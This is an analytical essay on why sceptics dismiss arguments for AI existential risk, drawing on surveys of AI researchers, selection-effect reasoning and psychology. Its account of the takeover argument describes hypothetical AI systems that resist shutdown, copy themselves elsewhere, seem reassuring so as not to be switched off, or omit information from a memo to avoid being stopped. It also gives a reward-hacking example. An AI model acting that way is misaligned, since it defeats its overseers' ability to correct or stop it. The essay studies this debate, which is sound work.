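# Why Sceptics Dismiss Unfamiliar Arguments About AI Risk, and How Public Debate Could Improve

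## The dismissals that need explaining

AI risk here means the possibility that AI systems more capable than people could pursue aims nobody intended, and so cause human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. A sceptic, in the broad sense, doubts that this could happen or thinks it does not deserve attention. The concerned are people who think the risk is large enough to act on. Many listeners reject the idea within minutes of first hearing it. In a typical exchange, one person says AI could one day end human control, and the other answers that people could just switch it off.

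The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, calls this a very common reply. He answers that a computer virus is a crude form of malevolent AI, and nobody can simply turn a virus off. But a virus survives because it has already spread across machines that no single person controls, so the comparison helps only if an AI system would also have spread before anyone tried to turn it off. The two people disagree partly about whether it would, and the listener has not yet heard why anyone expects it to.

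### The AI risk argument in outline

Philosophers have written the argument out in several versions. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out one by Joe Carlsmith in six premises, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, give a similar chain of reasoning in five steps. The two overlap enough to merge:

1. People will be able to build AI systems that plan and act towards goals, and that exceed human ability in skills that bring power, such as strategy and persuasion.
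2. Companies and states will have strong incentives to build such systems.
3. It is much harder to give these systems the goals their makers intend than to build systems that merely look good enough to use, so some will have the wrong goals.
4. Some systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people, and will resist shutdown and correction.
5. People will fail to stop them, and the result will be extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

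Carlsmith's version concerns what happens by 2070. He includes a separate premise that such an outcome would be a catastrophe, because a few people deny even that.

Small-scale examples illustrate premise 3. Thorstad recounts how researchers rewarded an artificial agent for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head, where it saw no dry tomatoes and stopped watering. Swoboda and colleagues use the older example of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and could no longer eat.

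Premise 4 depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of it in 2012. A final goal is what an agent ultimately aims at, and an instrumental goal is one that helps achieve it. As Swoboda and colleagues explain, a system that no longer exists cannot achieve its objective, so continued operation serves almost any goal. The same reasoning applies to gaining resources, improving one's own abilities and keeping one's present goals.

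If the argument is right, a capable system with the wrong goals would treat being switched off as an obstacle and plan around it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey with the same main title as the 2021 paper, mentions that the system could copy itself elsewhere or behave reassuringly enough that nobody sees a reason to switch it off. Neither requires the system to fear death. "Just switch it off" is therefore an objection to premise 4 or premise 5, and the argument contains a reply to it, though not necessarily a good one.

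According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the inference from instrumental convergence to catastrophe needs two further premises: that developers cannot reliably remove such default tendencies before release, and that superhuman agents seeking power could do catastrophic harm.

People often summarise their view of the whole chain as p(doom), an informal name for the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment. These estimates vary widely, partly because moderate differences over each premise multiply. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at about 33 per cent for the whole chain, while someone who gives each 50 per cent arrives at about 3 per cent.

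Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, objects that the argument for disaster depends on a long series of ifs, any of which could fail. That is true of any single route to disaster, but a person's p(doom) also has to include other routes, such as somebody building a dangerous system on purpose. Two people who quote the same figure may also have different events and dates in mind. Swoboda and colleagues propose reserving "existential risk" mainly for extinction, while the philosopher Toby Ord also counts a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who concluded that extreme confidence is hard to justify in either direction.

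### Four responses that look alike

A person who shows no worry about AI may never have heard the argument for AI risk, may have dismissed it without examining it, may have examined and rejected it, or may accept it but do nothing. Observers often confuse these cases, partly because people in different ones can say the same thing.

People can hold firm opinions on AI takeover without having encountered the argument. For example, someone might think the worry is that machines will become conscious and turn on their makers, and reply that machines cannot be conscious. That reply may be correct, but it doesn't address the takeover argument, whose five premises don't mention consciousness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls it a common misconception that only a conscious AI could be a threat. Unfamiliarity is not limited to laypeople, and a survey of 111 AI experts tested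 how many of them knew the basic concepts of AI safety.

Dismissal means rejecting a conclusion without examining the premises offered for it. A listener who hears all five premises and replies that this is science fiction, without saying which premise is false, has dismissed the argument. Yampolskiy includes that reply in his list of objections.

The reply that we could just switch an AI system off is harder to classify. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, an undated web post, lists what the reply assumes: that every AI system will have an off switch, that people will notice in time when a system is becoming dangerous, and that no system will manage to interfere. A listener who gives this reply may have considered those conditions and think they will hold, which means examining premises 4 and 5, or may have dismissed the argument without considering them. The wording is the same in both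 cases, so it usually takes a follow-up question to find out which has happened.

Thorstad is a clear example of someone who examined the argument before rejecting it. He accepts that power would be useful for many goals, but points out that this does not tell us what agents will do. Money would serve many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Anyone predicting catastrophe must show that many intelligent agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity, which is a far stronger claim than Bostrom's. Thorstad then examines the evidence for badly wrong goals and finds that many of the examples, including the one with the tomatoes, come from very simple systems.

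He also asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This is thin evidence about what a powerful system would do, rather than what it would write, but it does support his narrower point that an advanced system need not take its instructions as literally as a genie would.

Thorstad may be mistaken, but he has not dismissed anything. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* does not dismiss him either. It argues that his work shows a lack of support for the strong claim but does not refute it, and it grants that nobody yet has a satisfactory formal argument for the general claim that agents would seek power.

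Other people accept the argument but do not act on it, which Yampolskiy counts as an implicit form of denial. One attitude he describes is that of a researcher who agrees that the danger is real but prefers not to discuss it in public, because doing so could cost the field its funding or bring regulation. Further argument about the five premises will not sway this researcher, who already accepts them.

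Objections about priorities are compatible with any view of the premises. The best known is the Distraction Argument. In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction, talk of existential risk fuels hype and investment, gives technology executives too much influence over policy and turns legislators towards the future, and so draws attention away from the harms AI causes now. All of this could be true even if the risk is real, but speakers often combine the argument with doubt about the risk itself. In a 2024 interview Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, called the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She also denied premise 3, saying she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, and added that the whole subject takes the focus away from more important things. An explanation for her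 first two remarks may not explain the third.

### How two critics have classified the sceptics

The most detailed classifications of sceptics come from people who think the sceptics are wrong. Yampolskiy adapts his definition of AI risk denial from descriptions of climate change denial. It covers any rejection, dismissal or ungrounded doubt that goes against what he calls the "scientific consensus" about the danger. He reserves the milder word "scepticism" for doubts about future superintelligent systems, because the evidence there is weaker and nobody can test a system that does not exist. He also adds the "AI safety skeptic", who accepts the risk but doubts that anyone can make advanced AI safe.

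He then describes six types of sceptic:

- people with no training in AI safety
- AI experts whose expertise lies in some other part of AI
- professional sceptics, who question everything as a matter of habit
- commentators who do not know the literature
- people who know only weak versions of the argument
- people with a conflict of interest or a bias

None of these categories fits Thorstad well. The list has no place for someone who has studied the strongest arguments and found them unconvincing, and Yampolskiy writes that a sharp mind would find it difficult to read the best literature and stay unconvinced. He does value some doubt, and credits earlier sceptics with restraining the field's over-optimistic predictions. But because the list leaves out people who reject the arguments after studying them, it cannot show how common they are.

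Yampolskiy sorts the objections into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The technical group is the largest, with 13 entries. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cover far more material and sort it by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". The table pairs some common objections with the premises they address.

| Objection | Premise it meets | Group in Yampolskiy | Group in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy |
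|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is centuries away | 1 | Priorities | Crux of Time Illusion |
| A superintelligence would be benevolent | 3 | Ethical | Giving Up on Even Trying & Large Assumptions of Faith |
| A drive for self-preservation has to be programmed in | 4 | Technical | Negative Anthropocentricism |
| We can just switch it off | 4 or 5 | Technical | Giving Up on Even Trying & Large Assumptions of Faith |
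| AI cannot be conscious | None | Technical | We Will Be in Control / The Danger is Not AI |
| Climate change matters more | None | Priorities | Something Else Takes Priority |
| AI safety researchers do not write code | None | Biased | Gatekeeping, Ad Hominem, Authority Bias |

The 2023 headings present a verdict before the objection itself, and words such as "illusion" leave little room for an objection to be correct. The survey is a useful inventory of what sceptics argue, but it is worth much less as evidence that they reason badly, because it assumes that they do.

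The word "denial" raises a similar difficulty. It suggests that the question is settled and that doubters refuse to face the answer, and it likens them to people who reject climate science. Yampolskiy cites one definition that refers to the consensus "of the AI Safety community", a group that people tend to join because they are already worried. To his credit, he discloses that as a safety researcher he would gain if the field grew.

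### Three audiences, five explanations

Sceptics also differ in how much they know about AI and what they have at stake. AI researchers know the technology, and many of them earn their living from it. Policymakers have to weigh this risk against other demands on their time, and they hear from companies as well as voters. Most of the public have no professional stake in AI risk and know of it, if at all, from films and headlines. A threatened livelihood might explain a researcher's doubts, but ignorance of the subject is a more plausible explanation for a pensioner's.

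Some older polls in *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* suggest that the reasons vary. In a 2022 poll of 97 AI researchers, 22 per cent said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities, would never arrive, and another 34 per cent said it would not arrive within 50 years. Both answers meet premise 1. Among British respondents to another poll who put the risk below 1 per cent, about a third doubted that AI would be able to defeat humanity, and a similar share doubted that it would want to. The most common reason, given by 61 per cent, was that civilisation would be destroyed before AI got the chance. The two polls asked different questions, and the researchers answered before the recent advances in AI, so the percentages are a poor guide to opinion today, but they do show that low concern can rest on quite different beliefs.

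There are five competing explanations for why sceptics dismiss arguments about AI risk. First, they may never have heard a sound version of the argument. Second, they may be protecting something it threatens, such as their livelihood, self-image or peace of mind. Third, they may take their opinion from colleagues, friends or their political camp. Fourth, quick dismissal may be a sensible habit, because there are more alarming claims than anyone has time to check. Fifth, the arguments may be weak, and informed sceptics may have noticed. Each explanation has a counterpart for people who are concerned about AI risk, who may also follow their friends or have careers that depend on the risk being real.

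## The view that sceptics have not heard the arguments

On this view, people doubt AI risk mainly because nobody has properly explained the argument for it to them. If so, people who know the argument well should worry more than people who don't, and teaching it should reduce doubt. AI researchers make a good test case because they are more likely to be unfamiliar with the argument than with the technology.

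### What 111 AI experts knew

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts that fits this explanation well. Field emailed 1,090 people who had at least a year of postgraduate experience in machine learning or a peer-reviewed paper. Most had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10 per cent replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent worked on AI safety.

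The respondents rated how well they knew eight concepts, four from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table shows the percentage who had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it. It omits "machine learning algorithms", which everyone knew.

| Concept | Meaning | All experts (%) | Academics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
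| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue what people value | 33 | 30 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors | 58 | 63 |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different final goals seek the same means | 63 | 70 |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77 | 80 |
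| Logistic regression | A basic statistical method for sorting cases into classes | 2 | 0 |
| Markov random fields | A way of modelling how many variables depend on each other | 41 | 44 |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Training a model to make its average error on the data as small as possible | 43 | 26 |

Nearly two thirds of these experts therefore had little or no familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea behind premise 4 of the AI risk argument.

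The respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI. Those who agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". In the rival outlook, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

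People who saw AI as a tool knew less about AI safety. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Among those more familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 per cent thought future AI systems would be mere tools, compared with 41 per cent of those less familiar with it. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. Field also suggests that public discussion may be partly to blame, because it often presents a cartoon version of the worry in the style of *The Terminator*.

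### How far the survey supports the explanation

Field's conclusion calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but the correlation reported for instrumental convergence is weak. Respondents who knew the concept better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a coefficient of −0.23, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Squaring the coefficient shows that the two answers share about 5 per cent of their variation. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.05 and −0.40.

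The more impressive-looking percentages for scalable oversight rest on very few people. About 23 per cent of respondents, or some 25 people, knew the concept at least fairly well, and only 15 per cent of those, about four people, agreed with the statement about turning AI off. Some of the 25 were probably AI safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. All nine average scores that Field gives for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. The safety researchers rejected the statement almost unanimously. If all seven were among the 25 and none agreed, the figure for the other 18 would be about 22 per cent. That is still well below 41 per cent, but chance could account for a gap of that size in such a small group.

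The low response rate adds to the uncertainty. People interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer, and if so, the field as a whole knows even less about it than the table suggests. They may also have been more worried than colleagues who knew just as much but ignored the email, which would exaggerate the link between knowledge and concern.

Experts may also know an argument without knowing its name. A researcher may have thought hard about whether an AI system would resist being switched off without ever learning the term "instrumental convergence". Only 37 per cent of respondents knew the term even a little, but 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. At least 14 per cent must therefore have accepted the claim while having at most heard of the term. The same caution applies to the machine learning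 terms in the table. Of these experts, 43 per cent had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, but that does not mean they cannot train a model.

The average scores for each profession make the explanation look weaker still. On self-preservation drives, with 5 meaning strong agreement, safety researchers averaged 3.71, academics 3.35 and people in industry 3.36, so the groups held similar views on the idea that sceptics are supposedly unfamiliar with. They differed much more on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, with averages of 1.57, 3.27 and 3.57 respectively, and on whether we can always turn AI off, where safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to concern premise 5, whether people would manage to stop a system that resisted them.

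Field's abstract understates how many experts had heard of instrumental convergence. It gives the figure as 21 per cent, but in the results that is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. A further 16 per cent knew it a little, so at least 37 per cent had heard of it, and more if anyone chose the answer "heard of it".

The experts' views also overlapped more than the two labels suggest. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated. Those figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least about a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. The two statements are consistent, because a danger can deserve attention and still be smaller than the people who worry most about it believe.

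Differences in how people reason may also explain the clusters better than differences in knowledge. Field cites the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes an engineering approach to AI safety from a philosophical one. Engineers reason from problems in existing systems. Philosophers are willing to reason about the limit of very advanced systems, using thought experiments that would be implausible for any system today. An engineer in this sense could know the AI risk argument well and still give it little weight because it is philosophical.

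A sceptic could use the same survey to make a similar complaint about people who worry about AI risk. The safety researchers were less familiar than their colleagues with the harder machine learning concepts, such as Markov random fields, so perhaps they worry because they do not know how the systems work. Both complaints depend on knowledge coming before opinion. But people who already find a risk alarming have more reason to read about it, and will learn the vocabulary by doing so.

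### Who is still listening after five rounds

The economist Philip Trammell has described how this kind of selection could make almost any claim look well supported. Noosphere89 (2025) quotes the core of his essay in a post of the same title, *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

Trammell imagines people who come across an unusual claim and hear a first round of arguments for it. How compelling the arguments seem to each person depends partly on how strong they are and partly on random error. People who find them too weak drop out. The others explain what still bothers them, hear a second round of arguments in reply, and decide again whether to go on. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the arguments in depth accept the claim. This may be only because people who found the earlier arguments too weak never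 heard the deeper ones.

A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the arguments for a claim are worthless, so each round of them is as likely to put a listener off as to win them over. A thousand people start with a score of 0. In each round, every listener gains or loses one point on a coin toss, and anyone whose score falls below 0 leaves. Anyone with a score above 0 counts as a believer.

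After round 1, 500 people are at −1 and leave, and the other 500 are at +1. In round 2, half of those who remain rise to 2 and half fall to 0, so nobody leaves. In round 3, the 250 people at 2 all stay, because they can't fall below 1, while half of the 250 at 0 drop to −1 and leave. The table continues to round 5 but omits the even rounds, because some people are then at exactly 0 and count as neither believers nor disbelievers.

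| Round | People who hear it | Above 0 afterwards | Share above 0 | Share above 0 if nobody may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 500 | 375 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 375 | about 313 | 83% | 50% |

By the fifth round, five out of six listeners believe a claim that nothing supports. Those believers can truthfully say that most people who have engaged with the arguments agree with them. A survey of all 1,000 people would also find that belief rises with familiarity, as Field found among AI experts. We cannot tell from this correlation alone whether the arguments for AI risk are good.

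In the same example, if all 1,000 people had to sit through five rounds, 500 would end above 0, about 187 more than the 313 who believe when people may leave. Those 187 left after an unlucky start but would have believed if they had stayed. It can therefore be true that many sceptics would change their minds if they kept listening, even when the arguments are worthless.

The same effect can occur among sceptics. Someone who starts a series of essays debunking AI risk is more likely to finish it if the early ones seem convincing, so the people who know the case against AI risk best will tend to be those who accept it.

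In a comment under the post, the LessWrong user Raemon replies that people can also look at how well the critics argue. Raemon was slow to accept the arguments about AI risk because they were complicated, and a clever speaker might have made a false conclusion sound convincing. One of the things that changed Raemon's mind over four years was reading replies from critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, who did not seem to understand or address the main points. It is reasonable to learn from this, because able people who set out to refute a seriously flawed argument ought to find the flaw fairly often. Noosphere89 accepts that bad objections are some evidence for the argument, but thinks the selection effect is so strong and so hard to remove that people can learn only a limited amount from arguments in such cases.

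Trammell's essay gives a more specific reason for caution when an argument has many steps. Suppose a case has five steps and each convinces 80 per cent of those who reach it. Out of 1,000 people, 200 leave at the first step, 160 at the second, 128 at the third, 102 at the fourth and 82 at the fifth, and 328 accept the conclusion. Each person who left did so for a reason that four in five listeners consider mistaken. A believer who collects the objections will find them all unconvincing. If the believer asks other people about any one objection, most will agree, including most of the sceptics who left at other steps, even though about two thirds of the audience rejected the conclusion.

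The AI risk argument has this form, and its critics object at different points. People concerned about the risk would therefore often think that critics keep missing the point, whether or not the conclusion is true. Some critics do miss it, such as those who object that machines cannot be conscious. A critic who has studied the replies and still objects, as Thorstad does, provides a better test than the average quality of objections. Raemon now reports having seen critics who engage with most of the real points, and finds that some of their objections are relevant to what people should do about the risk, though none has shown that the risk is small.

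Noosphere89 also quotes a harsher version of the worry from the writer 1a3orn. If a movement's opening claims are implausible, most potential critics will leave at once, and its later claims will meet little opposition. 1a3orn compares this to email fraud, in which an absurd story saves the fraudster time because only the most credulous people answer. An abrasive leader can have the same effect, since fewer critics will read what he writes. Nobody has to intend this, because belief systems that happen to repel their critics would survive better.

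*In group “consensus” could just be selection effects*, a comment on a discussion forum, applies the concern to AI safety and the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI safety. Its author worries that effective altruists underestimate how qualitative the arguments are, and how dangerous that is when combined with selection effects. When judging a qualitative argument, people rely much more on whether others found it convincing than they would with a calculation, which outsiders can check for themselves. Selection effects make that agreement less reliable as evidence.

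### What happens when researchers hear the arguments anyway

The way around the problem is to put the arguments to people who did not go looking for them. Field's survey included a small experiment of this kind. Each respondent read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and rated the nine statements before and after reading:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and textbook author, on why alignment is hard
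- an essay by Bill Joy that warns mostly about other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario of the near future
- a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, which served as a baseline because it mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk

Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance. They rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Field suggests that people may be defensive and find it hard to change their beliefs. The experiment cannot show this, because only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, only a large effect would have been detectable. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read is also limited exposure to an argument.

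Some of the readers' complaints were specific. One objected that the passage extended a trend from a few data points and ignored the possibility that progress might level off or stop. That is an objection to premise 1, and someone who fully understood the passage could raise it.

Long conversations allow a fuller hearing of the arguments. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) draws on interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Vael Gates conducted the interviews, presenting some arguments for concern and discussing the researchers' answers. According to *Interviews*, the project's web page, 92 of the 97 came from a random selection of submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, another major machine learning conference. Some of the people Gates approached may have declined, but the sample is much closer to a random audience than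 the readership of a forum.

The interviews focused on two arguments. The alignment argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The argument from instrumental incentives was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down or limited, which is also dangerous. Gates illustrated the second argument with an AI chief executive that needs human approval for its plans and leaves inconvenient information out of its memo to avoid being stopped.

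Of the 95 researchers who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation, as did 55 of the 91 who responded to the argument from incentives. These counts somewhat overstate agreement, because researchers who called an argument valid at any point were counted as accepting it, even if they also called it invalid. At least 18 people did both with the alignment argument.

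About three quarters of the researchers interviewed had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Among those who had not heard of alignment, 30 people, or roughly half, called the alignment argument valid, compared with nearly two thirds of those who had. This is better evidence for the explanation than anything in Field's survey, because it suggests that many researchers with no apparent view on alignment will accept a central part of the case when somebody explains it to them. But the other half of those new to alignment rejected the argument after hearing it from someone who took it seriously and had time to answer their objections.

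Sceptics who rejected the arguments usually gave reasons. Some expected engineers to solve alignment as a normal part of developing AI, or thought that testing would catch faults before release. Others said that perfect alignment is unnecessary, and that humans have alignment problems too. The most common replies to the argument from incentives were that designers would not give a system objectives that produced such behaviour, and that people or other AI systems would oversee it. All these replies address the premises, so these sceptics had examined at least part of the argument, though some of their answers may be poor.

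Gates then looked for predictors of sympathy for the two arguments. Having heard of AI safety or alignment before predicted sympathy "weakly but fairly robustly". Believing that AGI will happen at all was a stronger predictor, and almost a prerequisite for concern about the risk. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were also more sympathetic, with a correlation of about 0.37, although Gates did not correct for having run many comparisons.

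Researchers who had already heard of AI safety or AI alignment were about as likely as others to report changing their minds during the interview (correlations of −0.06 and −0.02, respectively). If lack of exposure were the main reason researchers were unpersuaded, those new to the topics should have changed their minds noticeably more often.

The conversations did affect many of the researchers. Of the 58 people with a recorded answer, 24 said they had changed their mind about something, though Gates notes that selection in who was asked inflates that share. Five to six months later, Gates contacted 86 of the researchers again, and 82 replied. Of those 82, 51 per cent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15 per cent reported a new action at work. A lasting effect need not mean greater concern, and researchers who had not called the alignment argument valid were more likely to report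 a lasting effect than those who had.

The interviews have several limitations. Gates both presented the arguments and recorded the answers, and people may agree more readily with someone they are talking to. The team that classified the answers did not work blind. The interviews also took place before the release of ChatGPT, when fewer researchers expected advanced AI soon, so some who rejected the arguments in 2022 because they thought AGI was impossible may have since changed their minds.

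A more recent survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), directly asked the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026 how much they had heard about the arguments. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then discussed the case for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and put counterarguments to him, and took audience questions. Eighty-nine people answered the same questions before and after the event, including how likely AI is to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded.

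| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The people who knew least changed their estimates the most, as we would expect if they had not heard the arguments before. The fall among self-described experts means little because it is based on only two people. But prior familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates before the event. If hearing the arguments raised estimates permanently, people who had already heard a great deal should have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers.

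Several things could explain why they did not. A talk's persuasive effect may fade, or people who keep reading may meet objections that cancel it. The audience may also have been unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was between 40 and 60 per cent, while the median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5 per cent. People who had barely heard of AI risk and were not worried about it had little reason to spend an evening on a book with that title, so the newcomers who came were probably more worried than newcomers in general. Much of the selection that Trammell describes would then have happened before the talk began.

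## The view that sceptics are protecting something

When Vael Gates put the alignment argument for AI risk to AI researchers in 2022, about half of those who had never heard of AI alignment rejected the argument. The second explanation of scepticism is that such people react defensively, rejecting the argument because it threatens their self-image, livelihood, group or peace of mind.

### Russell's "instantly regrettable remarks"

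Stuart Russell has explained some of his fellow AI researchers' objections in this way. The chapter "The Not-So-Great AI Debate" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) includes five quick objections under the heading "Instantly regrettable remarks". All five come from well-known AI researchers, whom he does not name.

| Remark | Russell's reply |
|---|---|
| Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world | Arithmetic is not intelligence and does not equip a calculator to take over |
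| Horses are stronger than people, and nobody demands proof that horses are safe | Strength is not intelligence either |
| Machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will | Everything that happens has a first time |
| No physical quantity can be infinite, and that includes intelligence | A machine can be dangerous without being infinitely intelligent |
| Nobody worries that black holes might appear near Earth, so why worry about AI? | People would worry if most physicists were trying to make black holes |

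Russell writes that a "perceived threat to one's lifelong vocation" can lead intelligent and usually thoughtful people to say things they "might wish to retract on further analysis". On this account, they could see what is wrong with their remarks, but the threat keeps them from looking. Russell answers each remark in a sentence or two and says that even these replies are unnecessary.

Russell gives a similar diagnosis of a report by AI100, a long-term study of AI based at Stanford University. The report said that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible", and according to Russell it offered no argument for this. In the book, he suspects that researchers want to be rid of the uncomfortable prospect of machines more capable than people, and that they are also driven by tribalism, an instinct to close ranks against perceived attacks on AI. In the magazine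 version of the chapter, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he gives only tribalism, as the main reason.

The five remarks are weak evidence of a motive. Russell picked them from dozens he had read or heard, so they do not show how researchers usually respond. He also infers the motive from the poor quality of the remarks, but people argue poorly for other reasons too. Someone who thinks a claim too far-fetched to deserve much time may answer with the first analogy that comes to mind. The remark about black holes may be an example, because the speaker was comparing AI catastrophe with highly unlikely events. Russell's reply shows that the comparison is bad, but a listener could accept the reply and still think the catastrophe improbable.

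Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, which sides with Russell, points out that his claim is modest. He argues only that AI will eventually become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing, and that this may be worth worrying about. That supports his diagnosis a little, because bad arguments are harder to excuse when the claim they attack is modest.

The AI100 sentence is stronger evidence than the five remarks. AI researchers have defended the possibility of intelligent machines against philosophers and mathematicians since Alan Turing's 1950 paper. If the same people call such machines possible when they describe their field's goals and impossible when somebody mentions the danger, the difference is hard to explain without a motive. But Russell does not show that anyone who wrote the report had ever said anything different, and the phrase "a race of superhuman robots" may refer to something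 closer to the films than to his own worry.

### Bengio's account of looking away

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, described his own experience of this in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023. He had read *Human Compatible* before it came out and understood its argument intellectually, but had not "fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophic outcomes.

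Yoshua Bengio writes that most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, and that it hurts to think they may have contributed to something very destructive. He says they therefore push the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. TIME's profile *Yoshua Bengio* reports that after encountering ChatGPT he needed all winter and much of the spring to begin to adjust, and that he found the change "very challenging psychologically".

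Lack of exposure cannot explain Bengio's earlier view, since he had read a full statement of the case by one of its leading advocates. But he also gives reasons for that view unrelated to self-image. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them, and he expected society to benefit from AI long before any danger arrived. He also thought it was hard to design safety mechanisms for kinds of AI systems that were not yet known.

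He did not avoid the subject of harm altogether. He helped to produce a declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, and he favoured rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. This fits someone who took risks seriously when he thought them close. It also fits someone who could face harms that regulation might fix, but not a harm that called his life's work into question.

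Bengio changed his mind after the evidence changed. He first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some, but within a month or two its abilities impressed him more than its mistakes. After GPT-4, he estimated with 90 per cent confidence that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. His career and self-image had not changed that winter, so they cannot have been the whole reason for his earlier view, though they may have delayed the change. Bengio was also looking back after changing his mind. People who come to think they were wrong may remember their earlier view as avoidance, even if it seemed at the time to be a sound judgement about a distant problem.

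### How a wish can become a belief

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which the wish to reach a conclusion affects which evidence a person looks for and how strictly they judge it. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, gave an influential account of how it works. Ziva Kunda, a psychologist at Princeton, distinguished two kinds of goal. With an accuracy goal, a person wants the right answer, whatever it turns out to be. With a directional goal, the person wants a particular answer. People with a directional goal still try to be rational, she argued, and they cannot simply decide what to believe. The wish works through ordinary steps of thought:

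1. The person would prefer one conclusion to be true.
2. They search their memory for facts and rules that support it. Someone who wants to believe they will do well at university may recall more of their past successes than of their failures.
3. They judge unwelcome evidence more strictly. In a classic experiment of 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students two studies of whether the death penalty deters crime, one finding that it does and one finding that it does not. The students thought the study that supported their own view was better designed and more convincing.
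4. They put the results together into a case that would persuade a neutral observer. It feels objective because they do not notice which memories they never looked for.

Suppose an AI researcher hopes her field is not dangerous. When asked about the risk, she remembers the failed predictions of the 1960s and a silly mistake a chatbot made last week, but not the times when progress surprised her. She then reads two papers about AI models, one alarming and one reassuring, and checks only the alarming one for mistakes. Everything she remembers may be true, and the mistakes she finds may be real. But if she had hoped for the opposite conclusion, she might have made an equally good case for it from other things she knows.

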